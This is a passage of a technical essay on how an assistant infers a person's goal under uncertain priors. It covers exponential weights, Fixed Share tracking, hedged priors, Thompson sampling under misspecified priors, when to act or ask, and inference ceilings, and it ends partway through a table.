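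Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, point out that Bayes' rule is a special case of exponential weights, with log loss and a learning rate of one. If an expert gave the person's action a probability of p, its log loss is −ln p. The method multiplies the expert's weight by e^(ln p), which is p, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one, which is how Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior.

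So Bayes' rule has its own worst-case guarantee, the earlier limit on the regret of a mixture, which becomes log₂(1/q(g)) bits when the prior is not uniform. With 16 equally likely goals, the limit is four bits, however many steps the person takes. The guarantee holds even if none of the experts describes the person accurately, but it then ensures only that the mixture does nearly as well as the best of those inaccurate experts.

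The extra log loss stays at four bits, but the extra mispredictions can keep growing. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998) show in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* that the minimax regret for log loss and squared error is proportional to log N and does not depend on the number of steps, n. For the probability of a wrong guess, it grows with √(n log N). Log loss and squared error penalize large errors disproportionately, so an unsure assistant can limit its loss by giving intermediate probabilities. It can't do this when it has to make an offer, because the offer is either right or wrong.

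The two aims call for very different learning rates. Suppose the student takes the wrong one of two branches one time in ten. Each time a goal predicts the wrong branch, Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by 1/9 relative to a goal that predicted the right one. Exponential weights, tuned for 1,000 steps and 16 goals, multiplies it by 0.86. A single click puts one goal nine times ahead of another under Bayes' rule, whereas a tenfold lead takes 16 such clicks under exponential weights. If slips are random and the error rate is right, Bayes' rule is clearly better. The slower method protects against behaviour that would repeatedly mislead a fast learner.

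The guarantee also covers mixtures of goals. For any set of weights u chosen in hindsight, Bousquet and Warmuth bound the assistant's total loss by the u-weighted average of the experts' losses plus a constant (one for log loss) times KL(u‖q), where q is the prior. If u puts all its weight on one goal g, the divergence is log(1/q(g)). If u is spread evenly over k of N goals and the prior is uniform, the divergence is log(N/k), which explains the improvement when several goals fit equally well. A prior therefore adds little to the loss bound if it is close to some combination of goals that predicts the person well.

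### When the goal changes

All these guarantees compare the assistant with a single expert or a fixed mixture. That is a poor benchmark for the earlier example of someone who saves 500 files to one folder and the next 500 to another. Exponential weights would keep favouring the first folder for about 500 files after the change, until the person had used both folders equally often.

Littlestone and Warmuth deal with this by not letting any weight fall below a small fraction of the total. The best-known method is Fixed Share, from Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*. After each ordinary update, every expert gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the method divides what it collects equally among all N experts:

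new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α/N.

Every goal thus keeps at least α/N of the weight, however badly it has done, and can recover quickly when the person returns to it.

The natural benchmark is now the best series of experts that changes a given number of times. The difference between the assistant's loss and the loss of that series is the tracking regret. Under log loss, with k changes in n steps, Fixed Share's tracking regret is at most

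(k + 1) × log₂ N + k × log₂(1/α) + (n − k − 1) × log₂(1/(1 − α)) bits.

The first term is the loss from having to find the right expert in each stretch, and the other two are the loss from not knowing when the changes happen. With 16 folders, 1,000 files, a single change and α about 1 in 1,000, the bound is 8 + 10 + 1.4, or just over 19 bits. If the student does not slip, and the assistant uses these weights as its prior for each file and follows the myopic policy, it makes at most 19 mispredictions on all 1,000 files, whereas the limit with the best fixed prior was one per file.

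Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, shows how to set α automatically. One can read α as the assistant's probability that the best expert changes at each step, so it is itself a kind of prior about how changeable people are. Bousquet's method adds no more loss than estimating the bias of a coin does, which is about six bits over 1,000 files. But it needs much more memory, because the amount grows with the number of steps as well as the number of experts.

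People often return to a few old goals instead of picking new ones. Fixed Share gives every goal the same share after a change, so it makes no use of this pattern. Bousquet and Warmuth instead distribute the shared weight according to past posteriors, giving the most recent ones the most influence. For example, a folder that was once a favourite keeps more weight than one the person has never used.

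The newer method's advantage depends on how many possible goals there are. Suppose someone switches 30 times among three favourite folders out of 226. Naming the new folder after every change takes 31 × 7.8, or 242 bits, while naming the three favourites once and then choosing among them takes 70, a saving of 172 bits. But locating the changes over 1,000 steps takes about 190 bits, and the newer method's bound counts these bits twice, which adds more than the method saves. With a million possible goals, the saving rises to over 500 bits and the newer method has the better guarantee.

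### Repeated assistance without a prior

In most of these examples, the assistant finds out what would have been right after each step. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider an assistant that doesn't. In their repeated game, each round has three steps:

1. The person learns their own preference for the round and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and takes an action in response.
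3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

The person knows what every other pair of actions would have earned, but the assistant sees only the reward it got, so it can't tell whether another pair would have been better. The person's action may be useful in itself, but it is also a signal, and the two have to work out what the signals mean.

Suppose a student has three kinds of task, writing, drawing and coding, and a control panel with two buttons. The student presses a button, and the program opens one of three toolbars. The reward is 1 for the right toolbar and 0 for a wrong one. A policy for the student assigns a button to each task, and a policy for the program assigns a toolbar to each button. Assistance regret compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

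assistance regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward received).

(Here α is the fraction of the benchmark that they try to reach, not the share in Fixed Share.) The best pair can handle only two tasks because there are only two buttons. If all the tasks are equally common, the pair earns two thirds of a point per round.

This small example has only 72 pairs of policies, so treating each pair as an expert would work. But with ten preferences, four actions for the person and five for the assistant, there are about 655 million pairs, and the number grows exponentially.

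### Why 63%

Efficient algorithms can reach at most 1 − 1/e of the benchmark, the roughly 63% mentioned earlier. To see why, suppose that each toolbar suits several tasks and the panel has k buttons. The program can then use at most k toolbars, so the best pair uses the k toolbars that together suit the most tasks. Finding those toolbars is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. If an assistant learned to do better, one could solve this NP-hard problem by giving it random tasks, waiting until its average regret was small, and reading off a good set of toolbars from its policy.

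The algorithm reaches 63% by first allowing fractional choices, such as half of one toolbar and half of another for the same button, which makes the optimization easy. It then treats the fractions as probabilities and picks one toolbar for each button. Suppose a task needs a particular toolbar, and each of the k buttons gives that toolbar a share of 1/k. The fractional solution counts the task as fully covered. Independent random choices would miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^k, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. So the task keeps at least 63% of its value.

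This limit applies to efficient algorithms for games of any size. In a small game such as the one with two buttons, a computer can find the best pair by checking every pair.

### How the two sides learn

The person and the assistant have to coordinate without seeing each other's policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose that the person run an algorithm that uses all past preferences to choose a pair of policies, and follow the person's half of that pair. The assistant would run a separate copy of Fixed Share for each action the person can take, and each copy would learn which response to that action earns the most reward. The assistant needs to know only its own list of actions and the rewards it receives.

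Whenever the person's algorithm changes to a new pair, the assistant has to learn its half again. The total regret is therefore at most the regret of the person's algorithm plus the assistant's tracking regret, apart from a small allowance for unusually many changes. They design the person's algorithm to change only about √T times in T rounds. The assistant's tracking regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds times the number of changes, which is

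√(T × √T) = T^(3/4).

If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the assistant doesn't have to learn each new policy by trial and error. The person gives a secret signal, a random series of actions unlikely to occur by chance, and then encodes the new policy in further actions. With four actions for the person, five for the assistant and 100,000 rounds, this takes about 22 rounds per change. The regret then grows roughly as √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Nobody knows whether this rate is achievable without agreeing on a code.

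In both cases the average regret per round approaches zero, but slowly. Halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds at the T^(3/4) rate and four times as many at the √T rate. The guarantees also get worse as the number of actions increases. If the theorems' unstated constants are taken to be one, then with four actions for the person and five for the assistant, the first guarantee ensures a positive reward only after hundreds of billions of rounds. With the code, it takes about a hundred million. The algorithms may do much better in practice, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the guarantees may overstate the effect of the number of actions. But these results concern what is possible in the long run, and they are not a sound basis for choosing an assistant for a student.

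### Preferences that react

These guarantees require the preferences to be fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an opponent can choose each preference after seeing all the earlier rounds, regret can grow in proportion to T, so the average regret per round need not approach zero.

In the game with two buttons and three tasks, for example, the best fixed pair in hindsight can ignore the rarest task, so it succeeds in at least two thirds of the rounds. But the student and the program choose their current policies independently, given what has happened so far. With only two buttons, some task always gives them at most an even chance of ending up with the right toolbar, and the opponent picks that task. They therefore succeed in at most half the rounds on average, and their regret is at least one sixth of a point per round.

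Real people's preferences change in response to help. Someone might get bored with whatever the assistant keeps suggesting, or take on harder tasks because the easy ones now go quickly. The theorem means that a guarantee for such people would need some assumption about how their preferences change. It does not show that assistance must fail with them, because they are not trying to defeat the assistant.

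### What the guarantee requires

The most demanding assumption is that the person can run an algorithm that needs the reward for every combination of actions and a record of all their past preferences. They have to follow its instructions even when another action looks better at the time. The faster scheme also requires them to press meaningless buttons for about 20 rounds after each change. A program could do this for the user, but it would need to know the user's preferences, which the assistant was supposed to work out.

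The assistant also has to see its reward. In the toolbar example, it could check whether the student used the toolbar or closed it, but the value of help is often harder to observe. Preferences must also recur often enough for the two sides to learn which signal goes with which response. Each side takes one action per round, so the theorems don't cover a long task with a single goal, such as finding a folder or building a house. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that extension open.

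Even with all of this in place, the benchmark is much lower than the omniscient assistant used for counting mispredictions. An omniscient program would open the right toolbar every time, while the best fixed pair would do so for two tasks in three. If the algorithm reached only 63% of the best pair's success rate, the student would get the right toolbar 42% of the time, compared with 33% if the program chose toolbars at random.

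## What a wrong prior costs and what insurance costs

In the helper-action model, we can measure both the loss from a bad goal prior and the loss from protecting against it in mispredictions. A small example is enough to compare them.

A person pages through 16 screens and stops at the one she wants. On each screen the assistant pre-selects either "stop" or "next", and she can confirm its choice or press the other button just as easily. The assistant's prior gives her a 0.6 probability of stopping at each screen she reaches before the last. Screen 1 therefore has a probability of 0.6, screen 2 has 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and so on. Screen 16, where she has to stop, has the remaining probability, about 1 in 931,000.

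An assistant that trusts this prior pre-selects "stop" on every screen, so it mispredicts once for each screen she passes. If the prior is right, the average is

0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … + 0.4¹⁵ = 0.67 mispredictions.

The myopic policy is optimal for people who, like her, have only one suitable button on each screen, so no assistant could do better without knowing her goal. But if she wants screen 16, the assistant is wrong 15 times in a row.

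### The bound for a wrong prior

By the halving argument, the myopic policy makes at most log₂(1/q(g)) mispredictions for goal g, whether or not its prior q is correct. The true frequencies, p, matter only for the average:

expected mispredictions ≤ Σ p(g) × log₂(1/q(g)).

Since 1/q(g) is the product of 1/p(g) and p(g)/q(g), its logarithm splits into two parts:

Σ p(g) × log₂(1/p(g)) + Σ p(g) × log₂(p(g)/q(g)) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

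The first sum is the entropy of the true frequencies, and the second is the KL divergence from them to the prior. Fern and Tadepalli prove this bound for any problem that fits the helper-action model. They leave open how much other errors in the assistant's model would hurt its performance.

The next table applies the bound to the assistant that always pre-selects "stop".

| Where she really stops | Entropy | KL divergence | Bound | Actual average |
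|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the prior predicts | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.67 |
| At each screen with probability 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 1.07 | 0.25 |
| At screen 16 on 5% of visits, otherwise as predicted | 1.82 | 0.71 | 2.53 | 1.38 |
| At all 16 screens equally often | 4 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| Always at screen 16 | 0 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 15 |

The prior in the second row is clearly wrong, but the error is harmless. "Stop" is still the better choice on every screen, so an assistant with the correct prior would make the same offers.

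The third row is more worrying, because the average number of mispredictions doubles even though the prior is right for 95% of her visits. The divergence comes from the last screen, which contributes 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.00000107), or 0.78 bits. The other screens together contribute slightly less than zero, because she visits them a little less often than the prior predicts. Assigning a near-zero probability to a goal that people have can therefore outweigh everything the prior gets right.

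### Hedging the prior

The obvious remedy is to make sure that no goal has a tiny probability. A hedged prior mixes the original prior with a small share, ε, of the uniform distribution over the N goals:

hedged prior(g) = (1 − ε) × q(g) + ε/N.

Both terms are positive, so the hedged probability is at least as large as either of them. Taking logarithms gives two limits on the mispredictions for goal g, and both hold at once:

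- log₂(1/q(g)) + log₂(1/(1 − ε)), which is the old limit plus a small constant;
- log₂(N/ε), which is the same for every goal, however improbable the original prior made it.

If the prior is right, hedging adds at most log₂(1/(1 − ε)) to the bound on the average. The figures for 1,024 goals follow.

| Uniform share | Added to the bound if the prior is right | Most mispredictions for any goal |
|---|---|---|
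| 0.1% | 0.001 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 16.6 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 11 |

A uniform prior alone has a limit of log₂ N, or 10. The 10% hedge keeps 90% of the weight on the original prior and raises that limit by only 3.3. Cutting the hedge to 1% adds another 3.3, so even a very small hedge gives useful protection.

With a 10% hedge on the 16 screens, each screen gets an extra 0.1/16, or 0.00625. The assistant then works as follows:

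1. Screen 1 has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.00625 = 0.546, so the assistant pre-selects "stop".
2. If she goes on, the remaining screens have a total probability of 0.454. Screen 2 has 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.00625 = 0.222, which is 49% of that total, so the assistant switches to "next".
3. On later screens the chance of a stop is lower still, because the uniform share makes up more and more of what is left. The assistant keeps pre-selecting "next" until only two screens remain, when "stop" is again very slightly more likely.

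If she wants screen 1, there are no mispredictions. Otherwise there are normally two, one on screen 1 and one when she stops. The average under the original prior is therefore 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

As in the earlier corridor of goals, an assistant with a uniform prior pre-selects "next" from the start and is wrong once, when she stops.

| Prior used | Offers | Average if the original prior is right | Most mispredictions |
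|---|---|---|---|
| Original | always "stop" | 0.67 | 15 |
| 1% uniform | "stop" on screens 1 to 4, then "next" | 0.68 | 5 |
| 10% uniform | "stop" on screen 1, then "next" | 0.80 | 2 |
| Uniform | "next" | 1.00 | 1 |

The last three also pre-select "stop" on screens 15 and 16. The 1% hedge raises the average by less than 0.01 but cuts the worst case from 15 to 5.

The best size for the hedge depends on how often the prior fails. Suppose some of her visits end at screen 16 and the rest follow the original prior. Of these four assistants, the one that relies completely on the prior is best only if fewer than about 1 visit in 1,200 ends at screen 16. The 1% hedge is best from there up to 4% of visits, the 10% hedge from 4% to 17%, and the uniform prior above 17%. Few designers could honestly say that their prior overlooks a real habit so rarely that they need no hedge.

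The hedge's advantage grows with the number of screens. With 1,024 screens and the same stopping probability of 0.6, trusting the prior could cause 1,023 mispredictions, while the 10% hedge still causes at most two.

The 0.15 in the general rule limits how much a 10% hedge can raise the bound, but the actual average can rise by more. For example, if the prior's stopping probability is 0.55 instead of 0.6, the same hedge on 1,024 screens makes the assistant pre-select "next" from the first screen, which raises its average from 0.82 to 1, an increase of 0.18.

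### Hedging between several priors

A hedged prior is still a prior. The same mixture describes the beliefs of a Bayesian who thinks there is a 10% chance that the data behind the original prior are useless, and who would consider all goals equally likely if they were. Coding theorists have studied the general case, in which there are several classes of sources, some much richer than others, and nobody knows which class contains the true source.

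Feder and Merhav (1998), in *Hierarchical Universal Coding*, analyse a mixture with two stages. The first stage mixes the sources within each class, using the least favourable weights for that class. The second mixes the classes, giving class i a weight of πᵢ. If the true source is in class i, the redundancy is at most

capacity of class i + log₂(1/πᵢ) bits.

The capacity is the loss we would incur even if we knew the class, and the second term is the extra loss from not knowing it. The proof is the same as for the hedged prior, because the whole mixture gives every message at least πᵢ times the probability that class i gives it.

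The hedged prior has two classes. The first has a weight of 0.9 and contains only the original prior, so its capacity is zero and its redundancy is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. The second has a weight of 0.1 and contains every person who always has the same goal, out of 1,024 possible goals. Its capacity is 10 bits, so its redundancy is 10 + log₂(1/0.1), or 13.3 bits.

An assistant could add a class of priors between the user's own prior and the uniform distribution. Suppose an office program has a prior for this particular user, a prior for each of 32 occupations, and the uniform distribution over 1,024 goals. It gives these three classes weights of 80%, 10% and 10%. If the user's own prior is right, the mixture adds at most 0.32 to the bound. If it is wrong but one of the occupation priors is right, the mixture adds at most log₂(32/0.1), or 8.3, to the bound for that prior. If none of these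 priors helps, the uniform distribution still limits the assistant to 13.3 mispredictions.

Feder and Merhav also prove that no other code does appreciably better for most sources in most classes, provided one can eventually identify the true class from the data. They suggest giving richer classes smaller weights, because a few extra bits matter less when a class's capacity is already large.

Over a series of tasks, the assistant can either reset the uniform prior's share to 10% on every visit or treat the two priors as competing explanations of the whole series and update their weights after each visit. Resetting can add 152 to the bound over 1,000 visits, while updating adds at most 0.15 in total. But updating can weaken the protection. Each time she stops at screen 1, the uniform prior loses weight because it gave that screen a probability of only 1/16. Two such visits reduce its weight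 from 10% to 0.12%, so if her habits later change, the assistant will be relying almost entirely on the original prior. Keeping a fixed minimum share, as Fixed Share does, adds more to the bound than updating alone, but it preserves the protection.

### Near misses

KL divergence doesn't measure how close a wrong guess was. If the prior puts all its probability on screen 8 and she wants screen 9, the divergence is infinite, just as it would be if she wanted screen 16. *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz, Lavastida and colleagues, 2024) instead measures error by the earth mover's distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. That distance is 1 if she wants screen 9 and 8 if she wants screen 16.

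They consider a program that searches a sorted list by looking at one entry at a time and learning whether the target comes before or after it. If the program always splits the predicted probability in half, it needs at most H(p) + 1 looks on average when the prediction is right, but the number can grow in proportion to the length of the list when it is wrong. Their method alternates between these splits and ordinary searches near the ends of the remaining range. Its expected number of looks is at most

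4 × H(p) + 8 × max(log₂ η + 2, 1) + 8,

where η is the earth mover's distance.

The constants in the guarantee are large. For a target one place away from a confident prediction, the guaranteed maximum is 24 looks, while plain binary search finds any entry in a list of 1,024 in about ten. Here the guarantee improves on plain binary search only for lists of more than about 17 million entries, although the method may do better than its guarantee.

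*Tree Search With Distributional Predictions* (Dinitz and Dong, 2026) extends the method to trees, such as a tree of folders. The extended method runs the ordinary search in parallel and stops when either search succeeds, so a bad prediction can at most roughly double the ordinary number of looks. An assistant can't copy this directly, because the person takes each step only once, but it can put part of its hedge on goals close to the predicted one. Suppose a prior over 1,024 screens puts all its probability on screen 8. With a uniform 10% hedge, the limit for screen 9 is 13.3 mispredictions. If half of the hedge goes to screens 7 and 9 and the rest stays uniform, the limit for screen 9 falls to 5.3, and the limit for distant screens rises to 14.3.

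### Wrong priors that last

Hedging would matter less if experience always corrected a bad prior, but whether it does depends on what the assistant observes. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses one of several options and observes only the reward from the option it chose. For example, a news site that picks an article for a visitor doesn't find out whether the visitor would have liked a different one.

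Thompson sampling is a popular Bayesian method for such problems. At each step the program draws one possible set of average rewards at random from its posterior and chooses the option that would be best if that set were correct. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, ask how much reward the method loses if its prior is wrong. Let d be the total variation distance between the two priors, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If average rewards differ by at most B and there are H steps, the expected loss is at most

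2 × H² × d × B.

The bound on the loss grows with the square of the number of steps, H, because errors build up. At any one step, the program with the wrong prior chooses differently from the program with the right one with probability at most 2d, on average. Over H steps, the chance that they ever choose differently is at most 2Hd, and once they have, the program with the wrong prior can lose up to B on each of the H steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a distance d of 0.005, the bound is one point over ten steps. Over 100 steps it is 100 points, the most the program could have earned. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the square is unavoidable in the worst case, with priors that cause a loss of about half of H²d when there are far more options than steps.

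Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a site whose visitors leave after a few articles has little time to correct a wrong prior. A common defence of Bayesian methods, that any prior will do in the long run if it gives the truth some probability, is therefore little help to such a site. They suggest learning the prior from many short episodes, some of which the program spends exploring instead of following its current beliefs. In a simulation with six options and ten steps per episode, a program that learned both the average rewards and the correlations between them from 5,000 exploratory episodes did nearly as well as one that had the correct prior from the start. A program that learned only the averages stayed well behind.

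A wrong prior can do harm over a long series of steps too. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) shows that if the prior gives the true set of rewards a small probability p, the worst-case regret over T steps is proportional to √(T/p). Reducing p from 1/2 to 1/200 therefore multiplies the regret by ten. In the helper-action model, the same change raises the limit from one misprediction to seven, and the limit does not grow with the number of steps. Liu and Li also find that the known guarantee for a version of exponential weights suited to bandits depends on the prior in nearly the same way, so the difference is not specific to Bayes' rule.

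In the extreme case, a wrong prior keeps the program from ever trying an option. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, simplified here to two options. The safe option yields one point half the time. The risky one yields a point either three quarters of the time or one quarter of the time. These two rates are equally likely, but the program's prior gives the higher one a probability of only 1/T², which is one in a million for T = 1,000 steps.

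Thompson sampling picks the risky option only when it draws the possibility in which that option is better, so the chance that it ever tries the option in 1,000 steps is about 1 in 1,000. Until it does, it gets no data that could correct the prior. The risky option is in fact the good one half the time, and the program then loses a quarter of a point at every step, so its average regret is about 125 points. The KL divergence from the truth to this prior is only 9 bits, which in the helper-action model would add at most 9 to the bound on mispredictions for a whole episode.

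A 10% hedge would largely solve this problem. It would give the better possibility a probability of about 5%, so the program would normally try the risky option within the first few dozen steps. Cai and colleagues also explain that the example does not contradict the usual long-run guarantees for Thompson sampling, because those guarantees assume a fixed prior as the number of steps grows. Under that assumption, even a prior of one in a million is eventually overcome, but in the example the prior gets worse as the series gets longer.

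The harm from a wrong prior depends mostly on whether the error changes which option looks best. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) describes a simulation with two options whose true average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. The program starts with 500 observations of each from a related setting and an assumption about how far the two settings can differ. When the data and assumption implied that the better option could average at most 0.54, which was too low but still above 0.5, regret grew only logarithmically. When they implied at most 0.45, the program chose the worse option in almost every round. The damage was smaller if the earlier data came from a program that had avoided the better option, because there were fewer misleading observations of it.

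A program can also get stuck without ignoring any option completely. Suppose it decides how many reminders to send each day and sees how many tasks get done. If it settles on three reminders and its beliefs correctly predict what happens with three, the results give it no reason to try one or five. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove that a Bayesian that chooses its own data in this way generally fails to learn the true relationship, even if its model includes the truth. If its prior is confident and close to such a self-confirming belief, its beliefs will very probably stay close to it.

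Valuing information for its own sake does not fully solve the problem. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026), by the same economists, shows that incorrect beliefs can persist even when an agent plans optimally, if future rewards count for even slightly less than present ones. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) traces similar results to Michael Rothschild in 1974 and notes that they also depend on discounting the future.

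### When a refusal reveals the answer

The assistant in the helper-action model can't get stuck like this, because a bad prior leads to bad offers but doesn't stop the assistant from getting evidence. When the person refuses an offer, she takes an action of her own, and the assistant sees it. If it wrongly pre-selects "stop", she presses "next", and the assistant learns that she doesn't want this screen.

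The assistant also sees where she stops, so it can correct its prior for the next visit. How quickly it does so depends on how much weight it gives the original prior. Suppose she always wants screen 16, and the assistant treats its original prior as ten imaginary past visits. It makes 15 mispredictions on her first visit, one on her second, and none after her third. If the prior counts as 1,000 imaginary visits, it makes 15 on the first visit and six on the second, and it takes 200 visits to stop making them, by which time it has made over 340.

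FolderPredictor is close to this favourable case, because the person can always browse to a folder it did not suggest, and the program records where the file went. A news site that decides which articles people see is much closer to the bandit problem. A designer can move the same assistant from one case to the other by changing what it is allowed to do. For example, if the assistant turned the page itself instead of pre-selecting a button, it would observe the person's own choice only when they turned back.

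## When a wrong guess does harm or cannot be corrected

An assistant that turns pages for someone will sometimes turn one too soon, and the reader loses a second or two. If an assistant deletes the wrong file, the person can lose hours of work. The helper-action model leaves out such losses because it assumes the person can ignore useless help without losing anything. Without that assumption, an assistant that rarely mispredicts can still do a lot of damage.

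### Act, ask or do nothing

Suppose a student is running out of disk space and wants to delete one of two folders, Draft A or Draft B. If the assistant deletes the right one, the student saves a minute. If it deletes the wrong one, the student loses ten minutes rebuilding it. If it does nothing, the student neither saves nor loses time. The assistant can also ask first, which takes 0.6 minutes but always leads to the right folder, so the student saves 0.4 minutes for certain.

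The assistant is 95% sure that the student means Draft A. If it deletes Draft A without asking, the expected saving is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 minutes.

This is slightly more than 0.4, so the assistant goes ahead. But if it should have been only 60% sure, the true expectation is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 minutes.

The KL divergence from the true probabilities to the assistant's is only 0.8 bits, which would add at most 0.8 to the limit on mispredictions in the helper-action model. Here the error loses the student 3.8 minutes compared with asking, although the assistant could have saved at most one minute.

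With two goals and a uniform prior, log₂ N limits the assistant to one misprediction, but one is enough to do harm. We could limit the total harm by multiplying the number of mispredictions allowed by the harm each can do, but the result may be too large to be useful. The halving argument can also fail, because it assumes that the person responds to a bad offer by continuing the task. A student who has just lost a folder will try to restore it instead, which may reveal nothing about what they wanted to do next.

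The omniscient assistant saves one minute whichever folder the student means, so the regrets are as follows.

| Option | Saved if A is right | Saved if B is right | Regret for A | Regret for B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A | 1 | −10 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Delete B | −10 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Ask | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minimax regret therefore asks. If the 95% is right, this gives up only 0.05 minutes on average, which is very cheap insurance.

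A Bayesian who doubts the prior will usually ask too. Acting beats asking only if the assistant is more than 94.5% sure. Just a 1.3% chance that the right figure is 60% instead of 95% brings the average below that level. The 10% hedge from the previous section also brings it below, lowering 95% to 90.5%.

### When to hold back

The student might also not want to delete anything, in which case even a question would be a nuisance. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a program called LookOut that faced this problem. It read the email a person had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then waited, asked or opened the calendar without asking, depending on that probability and how bad a mistake would be.

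To choose between acting and waiting, Horvitz compares their expected values. They are equal at the probability

p\* = harm / (harm + benefit),

where the harm is what an unwanted action loses compared with waiting, and the benefit is what a wanted action gains. With a harm of ten minutes and a benefit of one, p\* is 10/11, so the assistant should act only if it is at least 91% sure.

We can add asking to the same calculation. Suppose the assistant could delete one particular folder, and p is the probability that the student wants it deleted. A question saves 0.4 minutes if they do and wastes 0.6 if they don't, so its expected value is p − 0.6. The expected value of acting is 11p − 10. The assistant should therefore do nothing if p is below 60%, ask if p is between 60% and 94%, and act if p is above 94%.

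If the folder goes to a recycle bin, a mistake might lose the student one minute instead of ten. Acting then saves the student 2p − 1 minutes on average, so the assistant should act whenever p is above 50%, and asking is never worthwhile. The recycle bin also protects against a bad prior. An assistant that is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure saves the student 0.2 minutes on average instead of losing them 3.4.

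Horvitz likewise recommends making wrong guesses less harmful. If LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week. If someone ignored its question, LookOut withdrew, though it waited longer when it estimated that they probably wanted help. Limiting the harm from wrong guesses is often easier than improving the probabilities behind them, and it works whatever is wrong with those probabilities.

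A program can also decide when to ask without using probabilities. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* uses questions meant to reduce the largest possible regret.

### Mistakes that cost more the longer they last

A robot arm heading for the wrong object wastes time at every step until it changes course. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kim, Ballyk and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for robots that people control with brain signals. At each step, a program called a decoder guesses the goal from the signals. The robot combines all the guesses so far and heads for the most likely goal.

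What matters most is whether the decoder's guesses eventually distinguish every pair of goals. If they do, the probability of heading for the wrong goal falls exponentially. With K equally common goals, the expected number of steps towards a wrong goal is at most

(K − 1) / (e^Γ − 1),

however long the task lasts. Here Γ, the Chernoff information, measures how different the decoder's guesses are for the two goals that are hardest to tell apart. If two goals produce exactly the same pattern of guesses, Γ is zero. The robot then has at least a 1/K chance of heading for the wrong goal at every step, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

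A decoder can be accurate overall and still be unable to tell two goals apart. Suppose it recognises eight of ten equally common goals perfectly but guesses "cup" whether the person wants the cup or the bowl. It is right 90% of the time, but no amount of further evidence will reveal that someone wants the bowl, so the choice between cup and bowl always depends on the goal prior. When the decoder can distinguish the goals, a bad prior only delays the right choice, as long as it gives the true goal a nonzero probability.

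In simulations with four goals, Kim and colleagues compared five decoders that were each correct half the time, and found that their regret over 600 steps ranged from 22.7 to 162.6. In a test on recorded brain signals, two decoders each got 20 of 57 trials right, but their regrets on new data were 11.3 and 108.8. The decoder with the higher regret was also less accurate on the new data, at 35% compared with 48%, which may explain part of the gap in regret.

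### When one action is not enough

In a short task, a robot may finish the job before the person can correct it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac give the example of a person and a robot building a shape out of blocks. The person adds one block to a stack of two, and then the robot adds another. The finished shape can be wide, with both new blocks at the side, or tall, with one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

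The robot interprets actions literally, as if the person were building alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to put their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could put it in either place, so the robot assumes they choose each half the time. If the prior probability of the wide shape is b and the person puts a block at the side, the posterior is

b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b).

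With a prior of 20% on the wide shape, the posterior is 33%. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with a block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also completes the tall shape. So a person who wants the wide shape has no way to get it. This happens whenever the prior on the wide shape is below one third.

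Lazarski and Fisac call this limit on the posterior an inference ceiling. It can't be raised by assuming that the person is more rational, because the formula already assumes that they never make a mistake. In general, suppose the true goal has k best actions, and the other goal has m best actions that include all of these. After one of the k shared actions, the posterior is

m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b)).

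If the two goals have exactly the same best actions, the posterior equals the prior and the robot learns nothing.

Hedging helps much less here than it did with the 16 screens. A 10% hedge raises a prior of 10% to only 14%, and raising it to one third would take a hedge of about 58%. With the screens, the person could keep refusing offers, and each refusal was evidence against the prior, but here the robot places the last block after seeing only one action.

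### Reading actions as signals

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is for the robot to treat the person's action as a deliberate signal. It works out what the signal would mean in three steps:

1. Imagine a literal robot that usually makes its best move but sometimes makes the other one.
2. Work out which first block would be best for a person working with that robot.
3. Interpret the real person's action as if they had chosen it in this way.

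The table gives the expected score for each first block when the prior is 20%. Each correctly placed block scores one point, and each wrongly placed block loses one. The expected scores are calculated with Lazarski and Fisac's formulas for an imagined robot that makes its better move 66% of the time after a block at the side and 88% of the time after a block on top.

| Shape the person wants | First block at the side | First block on top |
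|---|---|---|
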